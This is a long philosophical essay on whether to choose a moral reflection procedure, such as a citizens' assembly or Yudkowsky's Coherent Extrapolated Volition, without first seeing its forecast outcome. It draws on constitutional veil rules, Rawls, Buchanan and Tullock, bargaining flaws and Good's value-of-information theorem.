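# What is lost by choosing a moral reflection procedure blind to its outcome

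## What it means to choose a reflection procedure blind

People have often changed their minds about what is right, sometimes drastically. Slaveholding was lawful in much of the world in 1800, and most people now count it among the worst things one person can do to another. Present-day moral opinion probably contains errors of that size too, though nobody can say with confidence where they lie. Anyone whose decisions will bind the far future, such as the drafters of a constitution or the builders of a very powerful AI, would make these errors permanent by locking in their current values.

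One option is to fix a method and leave the resulting values open. A *reflection procedure* is a specified way of getting from people's present values to improved ones. Its *outcome* is the values or verdicts it ends with, together with the world that acting on them would produce. Many procedures are possible, they may have different outcomes, and somebody has to choose among them. Should that person know each procedure's outcome beforehand?

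### Three reflection procedures

The simplest procedure is for one person to think for longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay on what a superintelligent AI should do, describes someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see, and prefer, a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Moral questions are rarely so tidy, but someone who spent ten years studying the ethics of eating animals, including the best arguments on every side, might well prefer her final view to her first. To make this a full procedure, someone has to settle how long she thinks, which books she reads, whether she works alone or in company, and what to do if her view in the tenth year contradicts her view in the ninth.

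In a citizens' assembly, a group does the reflecting. Organisers invite a random sample of the population and choose members by lottery from those who opt in, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes. The members then deliberate on the question and what to recommend. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a version called the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey the members, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the goal is to find out what a small copy of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

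South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Before receiving any information, 57.0% of the panel members who took a side favoured resuming. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The panel recommended resuming construction.

The third procedure, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), is far more ambitious. It is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In the essay's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his decision but defeat what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone alive and to much harder questions. The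 AI would model each person and work out what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think, had more of the character they wish they had, and had spent longer growing up alongside other people.

The AI then acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is not decided by majority vote, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable, the AI leaves the options open. Yudkowsky did not intend CEV to be permanent. He called it an "initial dynamic", a starting process whose first product might be a constitution, a different sort of AI, or an orderly shutdown.

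Yudkowsky has since become much more cautious about CEV. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page last updated in August 2023, he calls it far too hard a target for any project's first attempt at machine intelligence. He argues that an AI with an open-ended mission of its own is harder to make safe than one with a limited task, and that terms such as "know more" or "extrapolate a human" involve many value judgements that somebody would have to get right. He therefore thinks the first advanced AI should do a bounded job, and that a project might agree to try CEV with its second. In a note added in 2023, he says CEV probably was not a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt at all, even with a long time to deliberate. The proposal is still a useful example because Yudkowsky asked early, and in some detail, whether anyone ought to inspect its result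 before putting it into effect.

### How anyone could know the outcome in advance

People ordinarily learn what an assembly will conclude by holding it. With CEV, the AI could calculate the extrapolation before acting on it, so an answer would exist while the programmers could still switch the machine off. For procedures that people carry out, an *outcome forecast* (a prediction of the outcome, available before anyone adopts the procedure) has to come from somewhere else, and researchers have begun to ask whether language models can provide it.

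Language models predict the results of short experiments well. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that came out after its training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. But it consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

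Deliberation is harder to predict, because it takes days and the participants influence one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the Shin-Kori poll. With each of six language models, they simulated 498 citizens, each based on a real survey respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. These citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The real panel ended with 59% in favor of resuming construction. The simulated panels ended with between 31% and 49%, so all six models got the majority wrong. Their initial levels of support were also wrong, ranging from 29% to 89%. When the researchers reran the exercise without letting the citizens see what others had written, the final figures moved by at most nine percentage points, which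 suggests that the debate had little effect.

The test was demanding because the models had to reproduce the results of a three-day meeting with experts and moderators through a three-round exchange of text, and Jang and colleagues ran them with reasoning mode off. Turning it on might not help. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with artificial participants that started from the real people's answers. The artificial groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups did, by about 34 percentage points in ordinary chat mode and about 44 in reasoning mode.

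A third comparison, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters deliberated about national policy. Afterwards, the voters were less hostile to the opposing party by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Simulated voters run on GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those run on three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those run on a fifth hardly changed. The comparison is rough, since the real voters met and talked while the simulated ones in the main test only read a briefing, and newer models have since replaced all five. Still, the models erred in different directions, so there is no simple correction.

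At present, nobody should rely much on a forecast of what an assembly will decide, let alone of where a century of moral reflection will end. Whether to choose blind still matters, for two reasons. First, the people who choose a procedure for the whole of humanity, if anyone ever does, will probably have much better forecasting tools, and under CEV they might know the outcome itself. Second, even an inaccurate forecast can sway a chooser who believes it. That chooser is tempted to favour a result they like, but has no reliable warning of a terrible one.

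### Choosing with and without the forecast

Suppose a minister can put the reactor question to one of two assemblies, one meeting for three days and the other for six months. Good forecasts indicate that 59% would favour resuming construction after three days and 44% after six months. A minister who considers these forecasts when deciding chooses in *full view*. *Blind choice* means choosing by the design alone, with any forecasts withheld or ignored. A minister choosing blind would ask how the organisers recruit members, who writes the briefing, and whether anybody can understand reactor safety in three days. Ignoring a forecast after reading it is much harder than choosing without having seen it, and harder for others to verify.

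*Partial blinding* lies between the two, giving the chooser some information about the outcome and withholding the rest. An official who had seen the forecasts might tell the minister how far each assembly would shift its members' opinions but not in which direction. Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a person who would inspect the outcome of CEV and could only approve or stop it. Everyone except the judge would be similarly blinded.

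Institutions already hide facts from people to keep them fair. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Adrian Vermeule (2001) calls such devices veil rules and defines them as rules that suppress self-interested behaviour by making decision-makers uncertain how a decision will distribute benefits and burdens. He describes two ways to create this uncertainty. One is to show the chooser what citizens A and B will each receive, but hide which of them the chooser is. The philosopher John Rawls used this method in the thought experiment for which he coined the phrase "veil of ignorance", where people pick principles of justice without knowing their own identities or attributes.

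Real officials usually know who they are, so actual constitutions tend to hide what the choice will produce. The chooser knows that she is A but cannot tell whether A or B will gain more. Vermeule's simplest example is an official who regulates the stock market and must put her own assets in a blind trust. She knows the money is hers but has no way to tell whether a given rule will make her richer.

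Choosing a reflection procedure blind is like using a blind trust. The choosers keep their religion, politics and moral convictions, but don't know which convictions each procedure would vindicate. Under Rawls's method, they would instead know every outcome but forget their own beliefs, which officials in a real ministry can't do outside a thought experiment.

Distance in time can naturally create a veil of ignorance. Vermeule mentions an argument from the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, where participants urged one another to consider every social class, and large and small states alike, impartially, because their descendants would be scattered among all of them. The outcome of a reflection procedure that runs for generations is partly hidden in the same way. Good forecasting would reveal it, and people would then have to choose deliberately to stay ignorant.

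One limit of the comparison with veil rules concerns the bias the veil is meant to prevent. Vermeule writes about self-interest, which he extends to relatives, descendants and political allies. In the choice of a reflection procedure, *partiality* must also include favouring one's present moral opinions when choosing for everyone. A minister with no money in the nuclear industry may still pick the three-day assembly out of a sincere belief that the country needs reactors.

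Choosing a reflection procedure blind also hides much more information than most veils do. Vermeule accepts that veils generally withhold useful information, but the official with the blind trust can still study what her rule does to the market, even though she cannot follow her own portfolio. In Vermeule's other everyday examples, blind grading and screened orchestra auditions, the grader can still read the essay and the panel can still hear the music. Hiding the outcome of a reflection procedure conceals both whose opinions win and whether the resulting world is any good. Much of the disagreement about blind choice is about whether an outcome is more like the musician's name, which has no bearing on merit, or more like the playing.

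### Two errors that a forecast might expose

Full view of the outcome could reveal a faulty implementation, in which the machine or the organisers fail to carry out the chosen procedure. Yudkowsky's wiki page describes a scenario in which the ancient Greeks invent superintelligence. They wisely avoid programming it with their own ideal of glorious death in combat. They write a CEV mechanism instead and, to keep themselves honest, refuse to look at its output. When a superintelligence runs the mechanism, it behaves in a way they had not foreseen, and their world ends up as paperclips. No Greek wanted paperclips, before or after reflection, so anyone who glanced at the output would have found a bug, and the Greeks could have fixed it without favouring any one of them.

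A procedure can also run exactly as its designers specified and end somewhere terrible. The 2004 essay warns of a process that works "as designed, but not as planned", and the wiki page gives an example called the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, with full information and unlimited time to think, would still endorse a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. Yudkowsky stipulates that any reasonable method of extrapolation would give this answer, so the result can't be blamed on a bug. A minority who foresaw it could escape it only by overriding or amending the procedure because of where it led, which is what blind choice is meant to prevent. They would have an excellent reason, but people who merely disliked losing an argument would probably describe theirs in much the same words.

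Someone looking at a forecast may also have trouble telling an error from an improvement. In the second version of Yudkowsky's example, the Greeks look at the forecast and are horrified by a future with no glorious deaths in combat, even though the mechanism is working properly. If they had chosen blind, they could not have vetoed that future for that reason, but they also could not have caught the paperclips in the first version. When is the impartiality worth the lost information?

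## The case for choosing blind

Yudkowsky supplied much of the case for blind choice without fully accepting it. In his 2004 essay he tells programmers not to steer CEV towards results they like, but he also says he doesn't plan on blindly trusting anything. Economists and political philosophers supplied the rest, mostly while writing about constitutions. Hiding the outcome may stop choosers from favouring themselves, help opponents agree, or make the result legitimate. Someone can reject one of these arguments and still accept the others.

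### Keeping oneself out of the choice

Critics told Yudkowsky that CEV might be unfair to someone like Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks fairness means he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks what they would have him do instead. A critic can't request the world for himself, because Yudkowsky will delete the critic's name from any advice before reading it. The critic can only recommend a general policy, and "obey whoever claims the world" is a bad policy for everybody except the eventual owner, so even a selfish critic would do better to advise ignoring Dennis.

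Deleting names guards against greed, but it doesn't stop people from imposing their moral convictions on everyone else. Neither "Enforce the Qur'an" nor "maximise happiness" contains anyone's name, and people who would never seize the world for themselves might impose either with a clear conscience. Yudkowsky addresses a longer argument to such people, using the example of al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence.

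1. The programmers keep all of al-Qaeda's morals, but they are competent and cautious. They know they are not wise, and they are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake.
2. One of them proposes a thought experiment. Suppose an atheistic American Jew were writing a superintelligence. What advice would stop even him from ruining that future?
3. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there. But he would never take that advice, and he might misread the book if he did. Useful advice has to work for someone who is fundamentally wrong and doesn't know it.
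4. To persuade him to accept such advice, the programmers could point out that he would want them to follow it too. They should therefore follow it themselves.
5. Yudkowsky reasons the same way from the other side. He asks what he would tell the terrorists, and then does that. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, but to work out what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. They would also tell him to include the whole world in the calculation, since they could not get him to include only Muslims.

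Both sides arrive at something like CEV, and applying the same test once more leads to blind choice. Yudkowsky would rather the terrorists didn't look at the result before switching the machine on. If they discovered that everyone ends up an atheist, they would be tempted to meddle, so he wants them to go on imagining "Islam triumphant". Someone who would hide the result from the terrorists, and who follows the advice he gives them, should be willing to have it hidden from himself.

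The same reasoning rules out shopping among procedures. Gerrymandering ordinarily means drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party. Yudkowsky uses the word for searching through acceptable procedures to find one that suits the chooser especially well. The selection may be biased even if every procedure on the list is fair. Suppose a minister has sixteen reasonable designs for a citizens' assembly, and each has a 10% chance of producing an assembly that endorses her opinion. If she chooses blind, she has a 10% chance of getting her way. If she can forecast all sixteen results perfectly, and the results are independent of one another, the chance that at least one will favor her is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The assembly she picks will still argue in good faith, and an observer who inspects its design will find nothing wrong with it. Similar designs would probably give similar results, which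 would reduce her advantage, but she could still gain a great deal of influence without breaking any rules.

Yudkowsky accepts some searching and would allow about three attempts if the first failed. He also thinks programmers may try a few versions of CEV, provided that they look only for a coherent answer and stop at the first adequate version. He adds that a Last Judge should check the answer.

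Yudkowsky objects to writing favoured conclusions into the procedure, however decent they are. One correspondent worried that CEV would put inalienable rights to something like a majority vote. Yudkowsky shared the discomfort but would not add a bill of rights, because he saw no way to do so without, in effect, taking over the world. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He hoped that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights instead.

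This argument assumes that the choosers doubt themselves. A fanatic who is certain of a revelation has no reason to care what advice an unbeliever would accept, and Yudkowsky excludes such people by stipulating that the programmers are morally cautious. The argument also treats the two sides as if they were in the same position, which is uncomfortable when one of them is right. An abolitionist in 1800 who agreed to choose blind would have gained a lot if slaveholders controlled the machine and also chose blind. If she alone controlled it, she would have risked other people's freedom. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can tell from the inside which side they are on. That is a good reason for humility about most moral questions, but it is harder to accept about slavery.

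The bargain may also collapse once the parties see the result. Yudkowsky thinks that he and another sufficiently cautious project would not know whether they had anything to fight over, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care." A leaked forecast of universal atheism would give the terrorists something to fight over. They might keep their word out of fairness, but that is a lot to ask of people who have just learned their religion will disappear. Before anyone learns the result, the choosers could make the machine impossible to stop. This would prevent the parties from backing out, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake.

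### Agreeing before anyone knows who wins

Even people with no doubts about their own views may accept a blind choice if it lets them avoid a fight. Yudkowsky's wiki page on CEV gives the example of two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would satisfy neither, since both would think it wrong by a factor of a thousand. But they might agree to have the AI apply probability theory, with a preference for simpler hypotheses, and reach its own conclusion. Yudkowsky remarks that this is easier to agree on if the AI has not yet produced an answer, or does not reveal it.

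In the moral version, Alice and Bob suspect that their wishes would still differ after extrapolation. Alice would like Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI that follows her wishes and not Bob's. Before anyone has calculated the extrapolated wishes, she has little to persuade them with, because they have no reason to think that hers are closer to theirs than Bob's are. The obvious agreement is to extrapolate everybody. But if a forecast showed Carol that she and Alice would both end up opposing all animal farming and that Bob would not, the two women would have a reason to join forces against him instead.

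The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) explain why ignorance has this effect in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine someone choosing the voting rules under which a group will later make many decisions. This person cares about their own interests but cannot predict whether they will be on the winning or losing side of any particular vote, so they choose rules that would serve a person who sometimes wins and sometimes loses. People discussing the rules of a game before they play are in much the same position. They don't know which rule will help them at a given moment, so they all want rules that make a good game for the average player.

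Buchanan and Tullock also describe when it would make sense for someone to push for a partisan rule. She must be able to predict which issues will come up, and how some of them would turn out under the rule that is best for people in general. She must dislike some of those results and know of a rival rule that would give better ones. Buchanan and Tullock think people may often meet these conditions. But her gains must also exceed all her losses from the rival rule on other issues, and she would have to be almost omniscient to know that they do. Finally, everyone else must agree to the rival rule, and they have no reason to agree if it works against them.

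A good outcome forecast would give her nearly all of this at once. She could see each reflection procedure's outcome on every issue and add up her gains and losses. Only the need for general agreement would still constrain her, and a small group with a very powerful AI might not need anyone's agreement. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, such a group would choose fairly only if it could not see the forecast.

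The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that ignorance was essential to agreement in any large society. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he describes mothers whose children are all desperately ill. They could never agree on whose child the doctor should see first, but beforehand they would readily agree that he should visit the children in a regular order that lets him work efficiently. They would call this rule better for all of them because it improves every child's chances, though they know that some child will end up worse off than under a different rule. People deliberately create the same ignorance when they draw lots.

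The mothers and the scientists agree for different reasons, though. Each mother knows that her child could be last in line. Millikan and Nannikan each expect to be proved right, and Yudkowsky's terrorists accept extrapolation because they think it will lead everyone to Islam. If people agree because each side confidently expects to win, at least one side will be surprised to lose, having never really accepted that risk. An agreement like the mothers' should last longer, but it requires people to admit that reflection might go against them.

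Carlo Ludovico Cordasco argues that since people can't assume their own values will stay the same, it is rational for them to favour rules that preserve options they may come to care about. A man who eats meat but thinks he might give it up some day has a selfish reason to accept a procedure that vegetarians could win. However, this is a better argument for keeping options open than for hiding outcomes, because the meat-eater would want to know if a procedure were going to rule out most future options for good.

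Choosing a reflection procedure differs from choosing a constitution in other ways. Buchanan and Tullock's chooser expects a long series of decisions and can make up on one vote what she loses on another, but humanity might choose a reflection procedure only once. Buchanan and Tullock also say that their analysis has little relevance to societies split into lasting blocs, by class, race or religion, where one bloc already has a clear advantage. Moral convictions often divide people along such lines, and many people could guess, without any forecast, which procedures would favour their side.

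Hayek's account fits a reflection procedure even less well. He says that people with different ends can agree on means, such as a legal rule, because each hopes to use them for their own purposes, but a reflection procedure decides which ends to pursue. Hayek also trusted established rules because they had survived generations of trial and error. Even so, he thought they might prevent frequent small disturbances but not rare causes of total disruption. A procedure that will settle humanity's values has no comparable record, and its rare failures are the ones that matter most.

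People can also seek agreement with outcomes in view. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI. People behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. To meet that condition worldwide, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people. They can reach that conclusion because they can consider how different groups would fare, whereas people who choose a reflection procedure blind have to agree without knowing how anyone would fare.

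Even if they do agree, it is unclear whether the agreement still binds them once they learn the result. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem for Rawls in *The Original Position*. He imagines an owner who does not know on Monday what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday the owner learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Likewise, someone holding a ticket on a long shot might sensibly sell it for twice its price before the race, but that doesn't entitle a buyer to take it for the same sum when the horse is about to win.

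But Dworkin's examples concern agreements that people would have made but didn't. He thinks that if people actually contract in advance to settle their disputes in a certain way, that is a powerful reason to settle them that way, even if one party has misjudged his interests. *Rules and Justice*, a chapter Buchanan later wrote with the economist Geoffrey Brennan, defines just conduct as behaviour that does not violate rules to which one has given prior consent. On either view, people who actually promised to accept the result of a blind choice would have a strong obligation to accept it. Dworkin's objection therefore applies less strongly to blind choice than to Rawls's thought experiment.

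But very few people would actually have made the promise. Whoever chooses a reflection procedure for humanity acts for billions of people who haven't promised anything, and for later generations who can't. Their agreement is hypothetical, so Dworkin's objection applies fully.

Even the people who signed can only give away what is theirs, and a promise between two parties doesn't normally permit either of them to harm a third. The owner of the painting risks his own money, but the victims in the "selfish bastards" case are artificial people who did not exist when anyone made the bargain. Yudkowsky grants that a project's sponsors could not justify going ahead by appealing to fairness towards the other 90% of humanity, because they would also have to be fair to the people being hurt.

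### Whether a fair procedure makes its result fair

A more radical defence of blind choice is that a forecast of a procedure's outcome cannot reveal a moral flaw in the procedure. If a result is right simply because a fair procedure produced it, nobody can fault the procedure by looking at the result. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

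In perfect procedural justice, people have a standard for a just result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is guaranteed to meet it. For example, several people who want to divide a cake equally can have one person cut it and take the last piece. The cutter makes the slices equal because any other division would leave him with the smallest.

Imperfect procedural justice also has a separate standard, but no procedure is guaranteed to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. Lawmakers can design rules of evidence that usually lead to the truth, but a court may follow them carefully and still convict an innocent man.

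In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. In Rawls's example, a group of people gamble voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. Any distribution of money that results is fair, or at least not unfair, because fair bets led to it. Nobody could tell whether the game was honest just from how much money each player has at the end.

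Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of wealth and income in this way, within a just system of institutions. According to a 2013 essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, Buchanan had the same idea, and both writers thought that rules gain their authority when people choose them under fair conditions, rather than having it beforehand.

If moral reflection were like gambling, the case for choosing blind would be very strong. Suppose two players are betting on a roll and must choose between two fair dice, and one player knows how each die would land. If he makes the choice, his expected gain is no longer zero, and the game is unfair even though both dice are fair. He could use the forecast only to cheat, not to avoid a wrong result, because no result is wrong.

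Most people, however, think moral reflection is more like a trial. If slavery was wrong in 1800, it was wrong whatever a well-run assembly of the time would have concluded. On this view, a forecast that a procedure would bring slavery back is like news that a court is about to convict an innocent person. Rawls groups utilitarianism with such views, because a utilitarian can judge any distribution by whether it produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian who chooses blind knowingly gives up evidence, and needs to believe that the choosers' partiality would do more harm than the evidence could prevent.

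Some blindness also makes sense when there is a right answer, as in a trial. Nobody would let a prosecutor choose the rules of evidence after learning which verdict each set would produce. People who think morality is independent of any procedure can therefore still accept the argument against self-favouring, but they must also accept that the outcome bears on whether the procedure was good.

Yudkowsky's position is somewhere between the two. On his wiki page, he identifies what is right for a person with what an idealised version of that person would want, given all the facts, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge. Reflection sets the standard, but a real project can fall short of it through a bug or a poor definition of "know more", so in practice CEV is an imperfect procedure. Yudkowsky also denies that it would have any moral authority. If its result conflicted with his opinions,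 he writes, he would be under no obligation to change them. He recommends CEV mainly as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values on everyone else, which can be a reason to use it whether or not the result is right.

Rawls adds that a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out, which creates a particular problem for CEV. Almost any distribution of money *could* have come from a series of fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify a distribution. A citizens' assembly that meets and votes satisfies Rawls's condition, but an AI that calculates what humanity would decide after centuries of discussion does not, because nobody has had the discussion. A defender of CEV could reply that the calculation is the procedure, and that people can agree to be bound by it just as gamblers can agree to let a computer roll the dice. That may be right,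 but the fairness would then come from their agreement, and most of humanity has not agreed.

Rawls offers only limited support for blindness. Even under a well-designed social system, he accepts the resulting distribution only if it falls "within a certain range", and whoever sets that range has to think about outcomes. Glen Newey (2012) rejects the whole scheme, arguing that none of the three kinds gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice. One of his complaints is that the imperfect kind assumes there could be an authoritative source of justice other than procedures.

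Supporters of blind choice can make the more modest claim that a fair procedure makes its result legitimate even if the result is mistaken. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), a paper that treats the alignment of AI with human values as a political project, describes democratic decisions as legitimate, whether or not they are correct, because a democratic procedure produced them. The paper also raises the worry that emphasizing procedure might lead to worse outcomes. Still, a minister who thinks an assembly got the reactor question wrong may have good reason to carry out its recommendation anyway.

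An agreement based on legitimacy has a fair chance of surviving a disappointing result. Losing parties often accept election results, including ones they think are disastrous. But they can usually expect another election in a few years, and in many countries courts and a constitution limit what the winners can do to them. CEV might offer something similar, since Yudkowsky meant it as a first step that could rewrite or replace itself. If a procedure's result were permanent, the fact that losing parties accept elections would be poor evidence that the losers would, or should, accept it.

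## The case for looking at outcomes first

For several years, readers missed a serious flaw in one version of CEV. That version adapted a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for people torn between ethical theories. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. If one decision matters a great deal under their theory, delegates can use most of their influence on it and give way on the rest. Yudkowsky's wiki page applies the model to people instead of theories, so a small minority of vegans who felt strongly enough could protect animals.

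Bargainers need to know what happens if they can't agree, since nobody sensible accepts a deal that is worse for them than having no agreement. In Bostrom's original proposal, they bargain as if a lottery would make one of them dictator if they failed to agree. When the bargainers are people, everyone has the same chance of winning, so the rule looks fair.

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, noticed who would gain from it. Suppose that 99% of people, as dictator, would create a heaven for everybody, worth 1 to each person compared with a future that contains nothing. The other 1% sincerely want a hell for everyone except themselves, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. To a member of the 99%, the lottery is worth

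0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

If the 1% were merely selfish, and would keep everything for themselves without hurting anyone, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to everybody else, a hundredth less than heaven. Because the 1% are cruel, it is worth slightly less than zero. The majority would therefore prefer an empty future to the lottery, so they would agree to hand over every resource in exchange for a promise not to hurt them. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and to avoid it the majority would accept a future nine times as bad as heaven is good.

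The 1% would also like a deal, because they would lose the lottery 99 times out of 100. The result of the bargaining depends on how the two sides divide the gains, but the cruel minority can demand huge concessions without bluffing. Their bargaining power also grows with the cruelty of what they want, and a very capable AI could probably devise a much worse hell than any human could.

In a 2023 note on his page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The problem was easy to miss because the parliament was designed for ethical theories, and few people believe in a theory under which other theories should suffer. But some of the world's eight billion people will want others to suffer.

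Rawls had criticised a similar mistake decades earlier, in a footnote about the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide playing time fairly between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke, a pianist, would prefer silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the method would let him drum as often as he liked. He concludes from this result that something has clearly gone wrong, and he blames the method's starting point, which favours whoever has less to lose if they fail to agree.

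### Inspecting a design and selecting by result

A defender of blind choice can accept all of this, because neither critic needed to forecast an outcome. Cederborg imagined a population and worked out what the rules would lead to, and Rawls did the same with a drummer. Blind choice rules out forecasts for the actual population, but it still lets anyone examine a design using imagined cases.

Learning that a rule rewards cruelty doesn't reveal whether Christians, atheists or vegans will win under it. Nobody can use that knowledge to favour their own side, so people from all three groups can agree to repair the rule. They might start from a different fallback, or ignore any wish to harm a person who hasn't consented. Even the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance may reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they know general facts about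 psychology, economics and politics, and lack only particular facts about themselves and their society. They could predict that a rule would reward threats, and reject it for that reason, without knowing who would make them.

One rough test is whether someone can state the complaint without mentioning which opinions win. "Whoever threatens the worst harm gets the most" passes, but "Too few people stay religious" fails.

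This is the best reply that defenders of blind choice have, and it answers much of the case against them. But inspection finds only the problems that somebody thinks to look for. Programmers run one another's code as well as reading it, because reading misses many mistakes. The lottery rule was public, and many clever people had a reason to read it carefully. A forecast of the actual result could have revealed the torture without anyone having to guess what kind of voter would cause it.

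A defender of choosing blind might suggest testing the procedure on invented people. Organisers could simulate an assembly a thousand times with different populations and look for disasters, without ever simulating the real population. That would probably catch the lottery problem, as long as some of the populations included a few sadists. It would miss any fault that depends on a feature of real people the inventors left out, and simulated citizens are still a poor substitute for real ones.

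The test of naming no winners is also awkward to apply in the "selfish bastards" case, where 90% of humanity would endorse hurting artificial people. An inspector who calls it a flaw that the procedure lets people torture artificial minds is taking a side on whether those minds matter, even though the objection sounds like a complaint about design. The 90% could reply that they used the procedure to consider that question and decided that artificial minds don't matter.

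### The value of free information

People who favour full view can also appeal to a theorem. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, within a standard theory of rational choice, a coherent chooser never prefers to ignore free evidence. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson made a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

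Seeing outcomes first can improve a choice between two reflection procedures. Procedure A is cautious and certain to produce a result worth 6. Procedure B has a 70% chance of a result worth 10 and a 30% chance of a disaster worth −20, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A chooser who can't see the outcome takes A and gets 6. If she could forecast B's outcome perfectly, without losing any value by doing so, she would take B when it will go well and A otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.

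The general proof follows the same steps. Let *e* stand for a message that the forecast might contain and *P(e)* for its probability, and let *V(A|e)* and *V(B|e)* be the expected values of the two procedures given that message. Someone choosing blind has to take the same procedure whatever the message would have been, so the best she can get is the larger of

Σ *P(e)V(A|e)* and Σ *P(e)V(B|e)*.

Someone who reads the message first can choose the better procedure each time, and gets

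Σ *P(e)* max{*V(A|e)*, *V(B|e)*}.

After reading any message, the informed chooser can still do what she would have done without it, and she switches only if the other option has a higher value. Her total is therefore at least as large as the blind chooser's. It is larger if at least one message would give her a reason to change her choice.

The forecast doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it is right 80% of the time, both when B would go well and when B would go badly, following it raises her expected value from 6 to 6.68. If it is right only 60% of the time, she should ignore it and take A. Someone who followed it anyway would have an expected value of 4.56, and would have done better to choose blind. A bad forecast doesn't harm an ideal chooser, who knows how unreliable it is, but real people often trust forecasts too much.

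*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim, and examines the proof's assumptions. Two of them are that looking has no downside in itself and that it doesn't affect how well the options would turn out. Both assumptions may be false for a reflection procedure. A leaked forecast could end a truce between the people who agreed to the procedure, and Yudkowsky warns that a simulated future might contain things that take control of the mind of anyone who studies it.

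### Choosers who misuse what they learn

Good's proof uses the same values to guide a choice and to measure how well it turned out. When a minister chooses for the public, the values that guide the choice can differ from the ones that measure its outcome.

Suppose she is choosing between two assemblies. The better design is worth 6 to the public and the worse one is worth 4. Each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with her. If she chooses blind, both seem equally likely to agree with her, so she takes the better design and the public gets 6. If she has a forecast, she takes the worse design whenever it alone would agree with her, which happens a quarter of the time. The public's expected value falls to 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5.

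Good's theorem still holds for the minister. The forecast raised her chance of vindication from 50% to 75%, so by her own standards it was worth having. She is therefore unlikely to volunteer to choose without one. Other people will have to insist that she do so, unless she expects to be tempted and wants to protect herself in advance.

However, these calculations leave out disasters. In the example of procedures A and B, the forecast gained 2.8 by revealing when B would end terribly. A biased minister would make good use of that warning, since she doesn't want a disaster either. Her bias does most harm when both results are tolerable and one of them matches her views. This argument against full view is therefore much stronger for ordinary disagreements than for catastrophes, except when a catastrophe would benefit the minister's side and hurt someone else.

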